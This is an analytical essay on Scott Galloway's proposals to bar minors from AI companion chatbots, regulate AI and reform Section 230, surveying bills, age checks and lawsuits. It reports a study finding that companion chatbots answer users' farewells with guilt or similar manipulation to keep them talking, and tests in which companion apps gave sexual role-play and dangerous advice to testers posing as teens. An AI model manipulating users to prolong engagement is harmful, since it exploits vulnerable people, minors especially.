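# Scott Galloway's calls to regulate AI, keep minors off companion chatbots and reform Section 230

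## Galloway's argument from the failure to regulate social media

Scott Galloway is a professor of marketing at New York University's Stern School of Business but is better known as a commentator on technology companies. He writes the newsletter *No Mercy / No Malice* and hosts or co-hosts several podcasts, including *Pivot* and *The Prof G Podcast*. By his own count in *There Is No (Business) God* (2026), he has written six books and started nine companies. He is broadly optimistic about AI and mostly criticizes the companies that sell it and governments for not regulating them.

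Galloway wants to bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship such as friendship, romance or emotional support. He also wants to limit Section 230, the 1996 US law under which courts generally do not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, so that people who suffer harm can sue. His third proposal is to break up the largest technology companies. Tech.eu's *'It's frightening how concentrated this industry is'* (2024) takes its title from his description of the AI business. Much of his case for these proposals is that the United States let social media companies harm children for two decades and is about to let AI companies do the same.

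### The argument

Galloway made this argument most fully in *Age Gating* (2024), an essay about social media, and applied it to chatbots in *Love Algorithmically* (2025).

Galloway argues that social media platforms sell advertising, so they earn more from teenagers who stay on the screen longer, and they would lose some of those teenagers if they checked ages. A chief executive who answers to shareholders will fight age checks as long as the extra advertising revenue raises the share price more than bad publicity over teenage depression and suicide lowers it. This argument doesn't depend on executives being wicked, though Galloway sometimes writes as if they are, as when he said that calling Mark Zuckerberg a pornographer was unfair to pornographers. By May 2026 he was blaming voters and officials for failing to set limits more than executives for following their incentives, according to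 Shortform's *Scott Galloway* (2026), a summary of his interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*.

Adults can stop using a bad product, but Galloway does not expect children to do the same. He points out that under American law, children are rarely left to protect themselves, and he sees social media as an odd exception. Wisconsin forbade the sale of liquor to minors without parental consent in 1838, minimum drinking ages were common by 1900, and children today cannot vote, sit on juries or join the army.

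Families therefore bear the damage. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a company imposes on others and does not pay itself. Galloway wants companies to bear that cost, and in 2024 he named three forces that could make them do so: the market, plaintiffs' lawyers and the government. He dismissed the market because the consumers would be teenagers. He had more hope for lawsuits, which he credits with making cars, phones and talcum powder safer, but he believed that Section 230 prevented anyone from successfully suing a social media platform.

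The government had tried to regulate social media, with little effect. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had fined Meta $5 billion over privacy, but Galloway thought the fine should have been ten times as large. Several states had passed laws limiting children's access, but courts had blocked nearly all of them. He put some hope in the Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill that would have let the commission pursue platforms without guardrails for children.

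In the 2024 essay, Galloway told legislators that designing age-gating systems or writing detailed policies for platforms was a fool's game, because the companies would find holes in whatever they wrote. If legislators changed who pays, he argued, the companies would work out the age checks themselves. Little more than a year later, he asked for a flat age limit on AI companions, which is in tension with that advice. The two positions are compatible if the law sets the age, leaves the method to the companies and makes failure expensive, but he does not spell that out in either essay.

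Galloway extends the argument to companion chatbots because he sees the same incentives at work. According to a figure he cites, the average Character.AI user spent more than 90 minutes a day on the app in 2024, 18 minutes longer than the typical person spent on TikTok. He also cites Harvard researchers who found that some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation to keep the conversation going. He notes that Meta planned to use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and recommendations they see.

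The last step in the argument is that if the incentives are the same, the rules should come before the harm has spread. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes how policymakers treat a technology's arrival on the market as both desirable and irreversible, a habit Galloway wants to break. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, adds a more concrete reason to act early, drawn partly from experience as a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. American researchers could study the platforms only while the platforms allowed it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its public research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. If a government waits for proof of harm, it may need data that only the companies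 hold.

One premise of the argument, that plaintiffs have no route to court unless Section 230 is changed, is now harder to maintain. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing platforms that foster compulsive use and for failing to warn users adequately, according to American University's *What Does the Meta and YouTube Ruling Mean for the Future* (2026). In August Meta reached settlements with state attorneys general that could cost it about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). So American courts can make these companies pay even with Section 230 in force. Galloway could fairly answer that this took two decades, which supports his point about starting early.

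### Regulating AI in general, and a forecast for 2033

Galloway's case for regulating AI as a whole does not depend on protecting children. He made it on CNN's *Inside Politics* (2026) on 16 February, while the Pentagon was reviewing its contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's guidelines prohibited using Claude to make weapons or conduct mass surveillance, and the host, Dana Bash, asked whether it was wise to rely on companies to set such limits for themselves. Galloway called this reliance a failure of regulation. He said Americans had outsourced their ethics and civic responsibility to technology executives, who kept letting them down. His example was Sam Altman of OpenAI, who he said had ruled out both pornography and advertising but changed his mind under economic pressure.

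Galloway compared the situation with Ford, which he believes would still be pouring mercury into rivers if the Environmental Protection Agency did not exist. A carmaker that stopped voluntarily would take on costs its rivals avoided. This seems to me the best part of his case, because it explains why one company cannot solve the problem by behaving well.

In making this argument, Galloway called for agencies with expertise in the technology and a "rule book" for companies to follow, and he advised voters to elect people under 40, but he proposed no specific rules.

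Bash also asked Galloway whether he still expected social media companies to be regulated as tobacco and opioid makers were. He said he did, but admitted to CNN, "I've been wrong so far." He estimated that regulation took about 30 years for tobacco and about 20 for opioids. He thinks social media on phones made teenage depression and self-harm rise sharply from around 2013, and 20 years from then is 2033. He said regulation might take longer because of the money involved.

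Galloway's timeline is a rule of thumb based on two cases, and its result depends heavily on which events mark the start and end. If a very large payout marks the end, social media reached it in 2026, seven years earlier than his timeline implies. If a federal statute does, the end could come much later than 2033, or never.

Galloway's view of warnings about catastrophic AI risk changed during 2026. In February he was sceptical of the AI insiders who gave them. He asked what exactly the danger was, and suspected that such talk helped founders sell their product as world-changing. By September, a 27-year-old's resignation from an AI firm had set off public alarm, and Galloway described two options in *Oppenheimer, Inc* (2026). Society could regulate AI to reduce the risks and keep the rewards, or continue at full speed despite a widespread belief among researchers that superintelligence carried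 a non-zero chance of human extinction.

He had not become a pessimist. He still rejected predictions of a job apocalypse, still found the founders' late alarm "obnoxious and unhelpful", and cited medical successes such as a Cleveland Clinic model that helped cut the hospital's sepsis mortality rate by 41%. He also still argued that a few companies take the gains while the public carries the risk. But lawsuits, the remedy he liked in 2024, are poorly suited to the risk of extinction. They can make a company pay for a teenager's injuries, but nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so only rules that bind companies in advance are useful against that risk.

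### The dispute over social media and teenage mental health

The comparison is persuasive only if social media did serious harm. In 2024 Galloway called the evidence of harm overwhelming. He relied mainly on Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist and his colleague at New York University. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) attributes much of the rise in teenage depression and self-harm to smartphones and social media.

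Haidt later republished Galloway's essay in support of Australia's law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. In the introduction to *Scott Galloway Explains Why Age Gating Social Media Is Both Necessary*, he wrote that children with their own devices and accounts are likely to spend an average of five hours a day on the platforms. He estimated that something like 10% develop "problematic use", which he likened to a gambling addiction. He also wrote that the risk of anxiety, depression and self-harm rises substantially, especially for girls, while boys face a greater risk of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images). The two men are friends and recommend each other's work, so Galloway's agreement should not count as independent evidence.

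Other researchers have found only a very weak link between technology use and well-being in much the same surveys. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

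Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this average combines things that should be analyzed separately, such as television and Instagram, or boys and girls. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at around 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. That is ten times the earlier figure but still modest. Haidt also argues that comparing heavy and light users misses part of the harm, because once a whole class has moved its social life onto phones, girls who stay off them suffer too.

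A correlation of either size doesn't show what causes what. Reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, the psychologist Candice Odgers objected that studies following young people over time often find instead that those who already have mental health problems turn to the platforms more. The dispute has since reached the courts. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) attacked the verdicts against Meta and YouTube, arguing that experts keep rejecting the science behind them.

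"Overwhelming" is therefore too strong. A small average effect could still hide severe harm to a minority, which is roughly what Haidt's 10% would mean. How much that matters depends on the remedy. An age limit needs better evidence about children as a group than a lawsuit does, because a plaintiff has to show that a product injured one particular child, while an age limit restricts every child, including the majority who may come to no harm.

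Semafor reported in June 2026 that American politicians almost unanimously regarded social media as a scourge, even though some of the research remained contested. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said trusting social media companies was a mistake that the country should not repeat with AI.

### Where chatbots differ from social media

Even proof that Instagram harms its users would not settle how to regulate chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects that many bills simply copy social media measures such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose considers those measures ineffective and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

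The comparison with social media may not hold for financial incentives, because chatbot companies don't always earn more when people use their products more. Suppose a user spends *t* minutes a month with a chatbot, and each minute costs the company *c* in computing. If each minute also brings in *a* from advertising, the company makes (*a* − *c*) × *t*, which grows with every extra minute as long as *a* is larger than *c*. If the user pays a flat subscription *p* instead, the company makes *p* − *c* × *t*, which shrinks with every extra minute, so the most profitable subscribers are those who rarely log in.

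Companion companies that charge for subscriptions still need users to renew, and the surest way to prevent cancellations may be to make users feel attached. A chatbot's plea not to leave helps retain subscribers as much as it helps advertisers. Galloway does not say how much of these companies' income comes from subscriptions and how much from advertising, so his claim that their incentives match those of social media companies is partly an assumption. The claim has become easier to defend as the two business models merge. Belli notes that OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

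Chatbots also differ from social media platforms in that they write the words themselves, rather than ranking posts that other people wrote. Several of the harms on Haidt's list, such as sextortion, involve other users and do not carry over to a private conversation with a chatbot. The risks there are instead flattery and emotional dependence on the software. The company's responsibility is also easier to see when its own system wrote the message.

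Haidt's argument about the whole class moving online applies less strongly to companion chatbots. A teenager who quits Instagram may lose touch with friends, which is a good reason for a rule that covers everyone at once. Quitting a companion app doesn't cut a teenager off from classmates, so a family can more easily act alone if it knows there is a problem. Often the family won't know. As Belli points out, outsiders can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows on public profiles, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation.

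Direct evidence about companion chatbots would be more useful than any of these comparisons. After Babel, Haidt's newsletter, warns that the patterns of social media could repeat. It cites a finding that 8% of adult users of the companion app Replika said it displaced their in-person relationships, rising to 13% among those in crisis. These figures are self-reported, and most users did not report displacement. The newsletter also raises the concern that 13-year-olds would fare worse, which is plausible, but a survey of adults cannot establish it.

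## Keeping under-18s off AI companions

Galloway came to his view of AI companions after running something close to one, an avatar of himself that he shut down after six hours. He gets 20 to 30 emails a day asking for professional and investment advice, and can answer only a fraction of them. A former graduate student instructor of his, by then at Google, offered to build the avatar to reply much as he would. The Google Labs project drew on his podcasts, newsletters, books and public appearances, and had safeguards to steer the avatar away from mental health advice and from users under 18.

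In *Love Algorithmically*, published on 10 October 2025, Galloway wrote that the idea had sounded good at the start of the year. The deaths of two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, whose parents had sued OpenAI and Character.AI, changed his mind. He feared a young man might come to harm after seeking companionship from an AI version of a real person, including himself. He concluded, "No one under 18 should get access to an AI companion."

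Galloway wants to keep under-18s off companion chatbots because he thinks young people learn resilience from conflict with others. He shut down his own avatar even though it already had a safeguard against minors. Companions flatter, stay patient and don't judge, and he argues that teenagers who get comfort without conflict will be worse at forming bonds with friends, mentors and partners. This is plausible, but only if companions replace human contact rather than add to it. It also doesn't justify drawing the line at 18, since a lonely 20-year-old can avoid conflict just as easily. His reason for choosing 18 has to come from his older point that the law does not leave children to protect themselves.

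### What a ban would cover

Galloway's essay never defines an AI companion. His examples include Replika, Character.AI, a flirtatious character from Elon Musk's xAI and a wearable device called Friend, but he also discusses ChatGPT, the general-purpose chatbot Raine confided in. Legislators have had to define the term, and their definitions differ.

In 2025, New York defined an AI companion in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because a system must do all three to qualify, a company might escape the law by removing the unprompted questions. The definition also excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.

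California's SB 243, also from 2025, defines companion chatbots by what they can do. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The law exempts customer-service bots and some other limited tools. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that, outside these exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether the law applies.

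The federal proposal closest to Galloway's is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), which Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced with cosponsors from both parties. The original text covered chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or therapy. The Judiciary Committee's 2026 version covers only chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways. A chatbot can do this by showing lasting affection or engaging with "emotional disclosures from the user", or by keeping a fixed persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The bill excludes chatbots that can only discuss a narrow subject.

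The table applies the three definitions to four products. A court could read the doubtful cases differently.

| | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 | GUARD Act, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Character.AI persona | Yes, if it asks unprompted emotional questions | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT as a confidant | Doubtful, because it is not built mainly for relationships | Probably | Probably, once the user confides in it |
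| A homework tutor | No | Doubtful if it can also chat socially | No, if it sticks to schoolwork |
| Galloway's avatar | Doubtful | Probably, if it can sustain a relationship | Probably, as a persistent persona |

The ChatGPT row matters most because a ban on apps sold as companions would have covered only one of the two products in the lawsuits that moved Galloway. The GUARD Act's wording probably covers ChatGPT too, but that depends on what the user says. A company cannot know in advance which teenager will start confiding in a chatbot, so it would have to check everyone's age at the start or keep the chatbot out of emotional conversations with anyone whose age it had not checked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accepts that the revised definition is narrower than the original but finds its limits unclear.

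The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) instead lets minors use chatbots but forbids twelve features. It covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation. The chatbot must not suggest that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with the child. It also must not flatter the child, ask unprompted questions about feelings, encourage secrecy or use personal matters that the child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier.

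This fits Galloway's argument about friction better than a ban, because it removes the flattery and simulated intimacy he objects to while leaving the rest of the tool in place. It would cover a teenager confiding in ChatGPT. But it could restrict a good AI tutor, which praises effort, acts as an authority and remembers what upset a pupil last week. The act exempts research and technical assistance tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reported that Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

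The Addictive Design Act, a House bill from July 2026, would apply more clearly to Galloway's avatar. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), the bill would bar companies from offering minors features it considers addictive, including impersonation of a real person, typing bubbles and conversations longer than two hours.

A ban has drawbacks that Galloway does not consider. The think tank ITIF objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches, and that the bill excludes parents from the decision. The objection about tutors is weak because the revised text exempts narrow tools, but the one about therapy is stronger, since the bill would take away chatbots that offer emotional support. ITIF is also right about parents, because the ban has no exception for parental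 consent. Even the 1838 Wisconsin liquor law that Galloway cites as a precedent had one. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also proposed rules that would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

### The evidence on companion use and harm

Galloway relies heavily on Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In 2025 it worked with Stanford researchers to assess Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, using adult testers who posed as teenagers. The testers obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice, and the group concluded that the apps posed unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but they do not measure how often ordinary teenagers encounter such material or how many come to harm, because the testers were trying to elicit it and no teenagers took part.

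His "more than half" figure for regular use comes from the group's 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. But only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, and many gave entertainment or curiosity as a reason. For many of these teenagers, regular use probably didn't mean a relationship with the software, though Galloway writes as if it did.

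The Harvard study he cites, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025), tested the companies' conduct more directly. It examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot answered with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments, manipulative replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages as a neutral goodbye did. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. All the participants in the experiments were adults. The study supports Galloway's claim about incentives more than his claim about development, because it measured whether people kept chatting, not whether they were worse off a year later.

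His weakest claim is that therapy and companionship are the top use of generative AI. The ranking comes from a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Marc Zao-Sanders, who classified uses that people described in online forums. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. Studies of actual conversations show much lower shares. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which classified a large sample of conversations for OpenAI, found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% involved games and role-play. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional, and that companionship and role-play combined made up less than 0.5%.

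Neither company's study settles the question for children, because both excluded minors and neither covered Character.AI, which is built for role-play. ChatGPT was also handling about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even 1.9% would be nearly 50 million messages a day.

Experiments on companion use have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and other colleagues, found that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

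Both groups of researchers studied only adults, so their results cannot show whether companions stunt a 14-year-old's development. For now, the ban has to rest on precaution: the possible harm is serious, and most teenagers would lose only a form of entertainment. That argument is reasonable, but weaker than the one for banning specific features, such as pleading with users not to leave, which benefits hardly any child. Banning companions altogether would also take away a patient listener, which some children may benefit from.

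### Checking ages

In 2024 Galloway dismissed the idea that companies could not work out their users' ages, and suggested four ways of doing it.

A platform could collect enough information to confirm a person's age and then delete it, but it is hard to verify that the platform has done so. In 2025, hackers who breached a contractor for the chat service Discord may have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photographs, which Discord had needed for disputes about age. New York's 2026 act requires companies to delete age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. The GUARD Act is looser. It lets companies keep the data for as long as compliance reasonably requires, and it requires them to recheck users periodically.

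Galloway also proposed an independent body, public or private, to verify ages anonymously. It would inspect a document once and send the chatbot company only a yes or no, so the company would never learn the user's name. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, though it does not require an independent body. EFF objects to the GUARD Act on the grounds that millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank. New York's rule partly answers that objection, but it doesn't help people who distrust any check and would rather give up the service.

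His third idea was to estimate age from online behaviour and ask for proof only when someone seemed too young. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT in January 2026, and adults it wrongly classed as minors could correct the mistake with a selfie. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, reported that on one large set of photographs, the best software it tested for estimating age from faces was wrong by 3.1 years on average.

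As a rough calculation, if the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 3.1 years implies a standard deviation of about 3.9. With a pass mark of 18, about 30% of 16-year-olds would get through. Raising the pass mark to 25 would cut that to about 1%, but 78% of 22-year-olds would then fail and need to prove their age another way. Better software would lower both percentages, but a higher pass mark would still block more minors at the expense of failing more adults.

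The last of Galloway's four ideas is to check age through the device. A parent could enter a child's age when setting up a phone, and the operating system could pass it on to apps, so each company would not need to collect documents. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes new laws in Illinois and elsewhere that make operating-system providers ask for age information. This approach is probably the least intrusive of the four, though it fails when a child borrows an adult's laptop. An age entered by a parent would not be enough under the GUARD Act, which accepts a device's age signal only if it comes from verified identification.

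Galloway calls it a "fool's game" for legislators to design age gates. The GUARD Act largely avoids this objection. It accepts any commercially reasonable method that can tell whether a user is an adult, and allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. New York's list of twelve features is closer to what he warned against. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products, as Galloway had predicted they would.

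### The law in December 2026

No federal ban is in force. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The committee had made one large concession to critics by requiring age checks only for AI companions, rather than for every user of any AI chatbot as in the original bill. In June the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote, and in late October Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

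States have moved faster. In August, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed 16 enacted state laws. By November, their organization, the Future of Privacy Forum, had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year. Ambrose warns of a patchwork of laws that makes compliance harder without protecting children. The GUARD Act would not end the patchwork, because it lets states keep any law that is at least as protective as the Act.

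California has twice passed laws that restrict minors' use of chatbots without banning it. Three days after Galloway's essay appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to remind minors to take breaks and to block sexually explicit material. The same day he vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might bar minors from chatbots altogether. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that it limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

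Character.AI went further than either state. In November 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them more structured activities, such as interactive stories. Galloway got much of what he wanted from the company he criticized most, although no statute required the change. OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT, with parental controls and tighter limits on content.

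Any American ban also has to comply with the First Amendment, which ITIF accuses the GUARD Act of violating. Supporters can point to *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. The majority reasoned that a state may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them, so the check burdens adults' rights only incidentally. That reasoning would apply to a chatbot offering sexual role-play, but not obviously to one offering sympathy, because the state has no general power to keep sympathetic conversation from a 16-year-old.

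For that kind of speech, the closer precedent may be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The court wanted proof that the games caused harm, and the state had only correlations. Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. If they decide that they are, a companion ban would need the same proof, and studies of adults would be weak evidence. New York's rules are also open to challenge. A ban on deceiving children about whether they are talking to a machine looks like ordinary consumer protection, but the act also forbids a chatbot to present anything to a minor as its personal opinion.

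## Liability for harm and the limits of Section 230

Galloway has argued for lawsuits since at least late 2021, when he wrote in the essay *Facebook … What To Do?* that the toughest regulator in most industries is a plaintiff's attorney rather than a government agency. A factory expects to be sued if it dumps chemicals in a river, so it weighs the damage before it acts.

Section 230 removes much of that threat for online services, because courts may not treat them as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. Congress passed the law in 1996, after a New York court ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate at all. The court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for its users' posts because it moderated its message boards.

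Section 230's protection has limits, some of which appear in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, and a service remains liable for content it creates itself.

### Which feeds would lose protection

Galloway once wanted to repeal Section 230, but people who knew the subject better talked him out of it. He took his later position from Jeff Bewkes, a former chief executive of HBO and Time Warner. Bewkes told him that the threat of lawsuits had made traditional media more responsible, and that what had changed since 1996 was algorithmic amplification, in which a platform uses software to choose which posts to show to more people or to a particular person. Galloway's example is a teenage girl whom YouTube leads from one dieting video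 to ever more extreme ones. Any single video might do little harm, but the sequence YouTube chose is dangerous.

Galloway recognized that Congress could not simply exclude "algorithms" from Section 230's protection, because even a list that shows the newest post first uses one. He considered three narrower designs.

The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act would have removed protection from ranking that is not "obvious, understandable, and transparent to a reasonable user". Under this test, a newest-first list would keep its protection but a machine-learned feed would not. But opacity doesn't reliably indicate harm, since few users could explain how a harmless recipe site ranks its recipes.

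A "circuit breaker" would instead remove protection from any post that a platform amplifies beyond a set level, so moderators could concentrate on the few posts that reach millions. Galloway acknowledged that this could miss the most dangerous material, which may reach only a few people who each see a lot of it.

Galloway preferred the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act. As introduced in October 2021, the bill applied when a platform knowingly or recklessly used personal information to recommend material, and the recommendation contributed materially to a physical or severe emotional injury. This comes closest to the harm he describes, but the plaintiff must still prove what caused the injury, and research on social media is weakest on causation.

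The table applies the current law and the three designs to four cases. "Exposed" means only that the company loses its Section 230 defence. The plaintiff would still have to prove the claim.

| | Current law | Opaque ranking loses protection | Wide amplification loses protection | Harmful personalization loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post in a chronological list | Protected | Protected | Protected, unless the platform also boosts it | Protected |
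| A personalized feed of dieting videos | Disputed | Exposed | Protected if each video has a small audience | Exposed if it contributed to an injury |
| Text written by a chatbot | Probably exposed | No change | No change | No change |
| A chatbot persona created by a user | Description probably protected, replies probably exposed | Little change | Description exposed if widely promoted | Description exposed if harmfully recommended |

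Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations, such as a feed of dieting content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. The Fourth Circuit ruled the opposite way in a case against Meta in 2025. Galloway's preferred reform would settle much of that disagreement.

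### When a chatbot writes the words

The reforms would change little for chatbots, because Section 230 protects companies only for information that someone else provides. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is a provider of it. When ChatGPT writes a reply, OpenAI's system produces the text, and it is hard to name another author. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces.

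An AI company could answer that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt shaped the reply. That argument has some force when a chatbot repeats a web page word for word, but much less when the chatbot tells a teenager that it loves him, since no third party wrote that message.

Section 230 may cover only part of a chatbot persona that a user creates. On Character.AI, users could write a character's name, description and greeting, and the company's model then generated the conversation. The statute might protect the company from a claim about the description, for example if it defames a real person. It is less likely to protect the company from a claim about the replies, because the model wrote them.

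Congress could pass a short statute to remove the remaining doubt about whether Section 230 protects chatbots, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023. Galloway discusses Section 230 only in relation to social media in his 2021 and 2024 essays and does not mention it in his 2025 essay on AI companions, so it is unknown whether he thinks it protects chatbots.

### The cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

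Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida in 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after becoming attached to a chatbot version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the app's design was defective, that the company had failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Therapist". She also sued Google, where engineers had first built the underlying model.

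On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", although she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under that distinction, a missing age check is a defect in the app. Google remained a defendant as the alleged maker of a component.

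In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticizes nearly every step of the ruling. He considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, and he calls the line between an app's defects and its expression illusory. His objection is strong against a claim that a persona was too affectionate, because a chatbot's affection consists entirely of words, but weaker against a claim about missing age checks. Goldman argued that a missing age check could not be a defect because the First Amendment forbade the government to require one. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check requirement for pornography sites, so the First Amendment no longer rules out every such requirement.

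Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Galloway's essay on AI companions, published three months earlier, mentioned Garcia's allegation against the company but not the ruling.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, owing more than $50 million and blaming high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The filing is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits destroyed the company. In December a new firm called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims, as the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*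 (2026). Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) put the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million and reported that a Delaware court would consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. The new owner could then run the same chatbot without being liable for earlier injuries, while other people with claims from that period would share what remained with the other creditors. The two bids total about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts.

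Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, a far richer defendant, in a California state court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn users of the risks. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It blamed misuse and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also listed Section 230 among its defences, so who authors a chatbot's words is in dispute. Florida has also sued OpenAI.

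Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, argues that tort law, under which people sue over injuries, already regulates AI. *Garcia* supports his argument, because Conway applied ordinary Florida law without a chatbot statute. But the parties still had to argue over whether an app is a product, and courts in other states have answered that question differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, has not become law. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. For chatbots, the bill would achieve more of what Galloway wants from lawsuits than any change to Section 230 would.

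### Social media companies in court

Galloway wrote in 2024 that nobody could successfully sue social media platforms, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit had let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents objected to the filter itself, not to another user's post. Still, Galloway was close to right about results, since plaintiffs had yet to win a major trial over social media's effects on children.

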